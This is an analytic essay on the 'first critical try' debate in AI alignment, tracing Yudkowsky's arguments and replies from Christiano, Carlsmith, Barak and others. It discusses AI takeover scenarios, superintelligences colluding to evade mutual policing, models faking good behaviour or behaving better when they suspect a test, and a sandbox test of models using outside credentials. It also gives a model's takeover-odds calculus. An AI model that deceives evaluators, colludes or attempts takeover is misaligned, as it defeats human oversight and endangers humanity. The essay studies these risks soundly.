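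By 2022 Yudkowsky had added the word "critical" to the first-try claim. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where misalignment would kill everyone. He says they can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but once the system is strong enough, they can't learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. He thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the galaxy, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

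He also added two premises. The first is a time limit, his guess that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. The second is that a safe but weak AI isn't enough, because it wouldn't prevent someone else from building a dangerous one six months later. The first group to align a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop all the others. His stock example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he wouldn't really recommend this, but that it gives a rough idea of how much power the task would need.

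These additions make the problem much harder, because they mean somebody has to trust a very powerful AI by a deadline. Otherwise, people could keep to weak systems until they had learned enough from them.

By 2022, Yudkowsky was also asking much less of the AI than he had in 2008. In 2008 he wanted it to work out what humanity would want on reflection and to stay true to that through a billion changes. In *AGI Ruin*, he would accept a powerful AI that did one crucial job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone survived, he would count alignment as solved. He became more pessimistic even as he asked for less, so his pessimism in 2022 can't come from insisting on perfection.

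The third version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the history of AI into two periods. In the first, called "Before", AI can't kill everyone or resist correction. In the second, called "After", one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

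| Premise | 2008 essays | *AGI Ruin* (2022) | 2025 supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral laws | Argued at length | Assumed | A single remark, "Nature is unfair" |
| Irreversible extinction | Assumed | Stated | Stated |
| Uncalibrated challenges | Argued | Assumed | Briefly stated |
| A misaligned superintelligence would be lethal | Argued in separate essays | Illustrated with nanotechnology | Part of the definition of After |
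| Survivable failures don't teach enough | Mostly asserted | Argued | The main subject |
| Time limit | Raised by critics | Added as a premise | Absent |
| Need for a pivotal act | Absent | Added as a premise | Absent |

The 2025 version omits the time limit and the pivotal act because Yudkowsky and Soares now want everyone to stop. The argument about physics has become only a remark, and the rest does not depend on it. The later versions rely almost entirely on claims about AI.

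The supplement uses a hypothetical co-worker called Bob to explain the gap between Before and After. Suppose people are thinking of making Bob dictator of their country, and first let him play dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. They learn little from the test, because the townspeople can still beat him up, and Bob knows it. When he commands the army, he will have options he has never had.

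It also considers an objection from people who have a lot of evidence. In its example, aliens promise Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and destruction for failing, before anyone has discovered Newton's laws. Once Newton's theory had passed thousands of tests, scientists would want to send the delivery. But a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs about 24 per cent more energy than the theory predicts. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as Mercury's orbit turning about a hundredth of a degree per century more than predicted. A regulator would need great courage to stop such a valuable project because of anomalies that small.

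The example shows how a well-tested theory can fail outside the range where people have tested it. But the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was a warning, and astronomers found it and worried about it for half a century. The supplement gives no reason to expect fewer warnings with AI than there were in physics.

### Whether there has to be a critical moment

Yudkowsky and Soares define After as the period in which AI could kill everyone, so that period is dangerous by definition. The definition leaves open whether such a period will come. Lawfare's review of their book lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

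Carlsmith takes up the second of these in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He distinguishes several ways in which humanity could come to depend on the motives of AIs:

- A single AI could take over without any help.
- A group of AIs could take over by working together.
- A group of AIs could disempower humanity without any plan in common, if enough of them sought power within a short time.
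- The same could happen over a longer time, if people failed to notice and correct each case.

He thinks people should try to keep any single AI from ever being in a position to take over, for example by spreading power widely and improving defences. In that case, the simplest version of the critical moment would never arrive. He finds it much harder to rule out a joint takeover, because people would probably rely on some powerful AIs to hold others in check, and if all of them could coordinate, the AIs doing the checking could join the takeover. He suggests making coordination difficult, perhaps by monitoring how AIs communicate, but doubts that this would work for highly superintelligent ones.

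The supplement replies that any scheme for having superintelligences police each other also gets only one real test. That is correct if the scheme's failure would be fatal. But a world where catastrophe requires many AIs to fail together is safer than one where a single failure is enough, unless the AIs are all likely to fail for the same reason.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the best-known reply to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the argument. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, that "there is no one ensuring that the game is 'fair'", and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try.

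Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often treats the claim that there is one critical try as if it meant that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Researchers can build small models that fail in similar ways and work towards understanding what happens inside a network. Developers also train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so they don't have to carry a method straight from a very weak system to a very strong one.

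Christiano still thinks AI differs from ordinary engineering. Companies usually have to fix a product that doesn't work. But a company could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it might not have to solve it until it was too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has much less effect on the scientific one.

The two also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI's tendency to fake good behaviour will appear only at some high level of ability. If it appears about as early as the average problem of superintelligence, roughly half of those problems will first appear even later. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone will be dead before the later problems matter, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the others. This is a good answer as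 long as there is time between one problem and the next.

In May 2026 Yudkowsky replied to critics of this kind in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He says he never claimed that earlier systems teach nothing. His main example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost NASA $813 million. NASA had experience from other probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve, built up for eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted, under conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

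He uses another probe to answer people who expect to correct an AI's faults as they appear. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to make better use of its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a correction. People could likewise correct an AI only while their means of doing so still worked, and a misaligned superintelligence might have reasons to disable it.

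Yudkowsky chose examples of failure, while Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time. NASA had worked up to it in smaller steps. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the lunar surface and back. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA understood rockets far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, and that an AI, unlike the Moon, might try to deceive people. Neither his examples nor the Moon landing settles how alignment will go.

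In the comments, a reader defended Yudkowsky with the example of a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question. Likewise, the dispute is about whether people will learn enough, so critics do not settle it by proving that people will learn something.

This is fair, but it leaves Yudkowsky with something to prove. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker AIs to stronger ones, and that nothing in *Irretrievability* helps measure it. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, agreed. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects work with weaker AIs to change the chance of catastrophe substantially. That work includes learning how to control them, having them do alignment research, and making the rest of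 the world harder to attack.

Greenblatt also doubts that there is a single critical try. He mainly hopes that people will hand AI safety work over to AIs that can do it well. The critical try could then be the handover itself, the first time the AIs could take over by conspiring, or the superintelligence they eventually build. Another commenter thought that even a loving AI might not be enough, because all its successors would have to be loving too. By the earlier arithmetic, if each generation had a 99 per cent chance of getting its successor right, a chain of a hundred would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting every one right. Marks expects the dangerous rounds to end once people have handed over to AIs that can handle the problem properly from then on.

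### Many warnings, or none in time

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a disaster without earlier warnings is unlikely. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he replaced the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. The first does an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and still later ones run a town and then a province. For the book's story to come true, every Bob would have to seem helpful until one became dictator of the world, hiding their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

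Barak instead expects failures that grow in size. He admits that people might explain them away, but argues that humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all" rather than missing its only one.

Yudkowsky replied that even if failures people can learn from give way gradually to failures that kill the observer, people still have to make that transition. Suppose that, for an AI, being caught would be as bad as taking over would be good. It should then attempt a takeover only if it estimates its chance of success at above 50 per cent. A model that estimates its chance at 45 per cent wouldn't attack, but a slightly more capable successor that estimates it at 55 per cent would.

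The example assumes that every AI has the same preferences and judges its chances correctly. One participant in the discussion suggested that an AI with a 10 per cent chance might try anyway, because a stronger AI with other goals would soon replace it. Most such attempts would fail in public and give Barak the warnings he expects. But those warnings would be dangerous, because if ten AIs each tried with a 10 per cent chance of success, humanity would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten attempts.

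Another participant remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't matter to the machine. This is the strongest objection to arguing from the gap alone, since After can differ from Before without alignment failing there. The difference Yudkowsky's side has in mind is that a takeover would now succeed, which would give an AI that wanted one a new reason to act. That matters a great deal if the AI wants a takeover, and very little if earlier training removed that wish.

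*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the related argument that the methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to the next model, and so on. A commenter replied that this means repeatedly making an opponent a little cleverer and relying on it not to do anything drastic before its makers have updated their defences. Another commenter thought the trend was already bad. They said Anthropic's own reports gave less assurance about each new model, because its methods for detecting misalignment rely partly on models being too weak to hide it.

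The same test result could support both sides. Suppose a company puts a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and checks whether it will use passwords or files from outside. The model does so in 40 per cent of scenarios, and the company's next model does so in only 3 per cent. The company would then have found a fault and greatly reduced it without suffering a catastrophe, which is how Christiano and Barak expect progress to happen.

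But the newer model might also be better at recognising tests. Suppose it suspects a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. An overall misbehaviour rate of 3 per cent would then mean that it misbehaves in 30 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the true rate is 3 per cent and the improvement is as large as it looks.

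In the 2025 discussion with Barak, one reader wanted companies to nearly eliminate failures in their safety tests before building anything stronger. Another warned against that goal because researchers who have it will see every drop in the failure rate as progress. Researchers could try to find out what a model does when it believes nobody is testing it, by making the tests more realistic or by examining the model's internals. *A Closer Look at Before and After* accepts that such methods could help, but only as far as researchers' theory of how the model thinks is correct, and that theory would still have to hold for a superintelligence.
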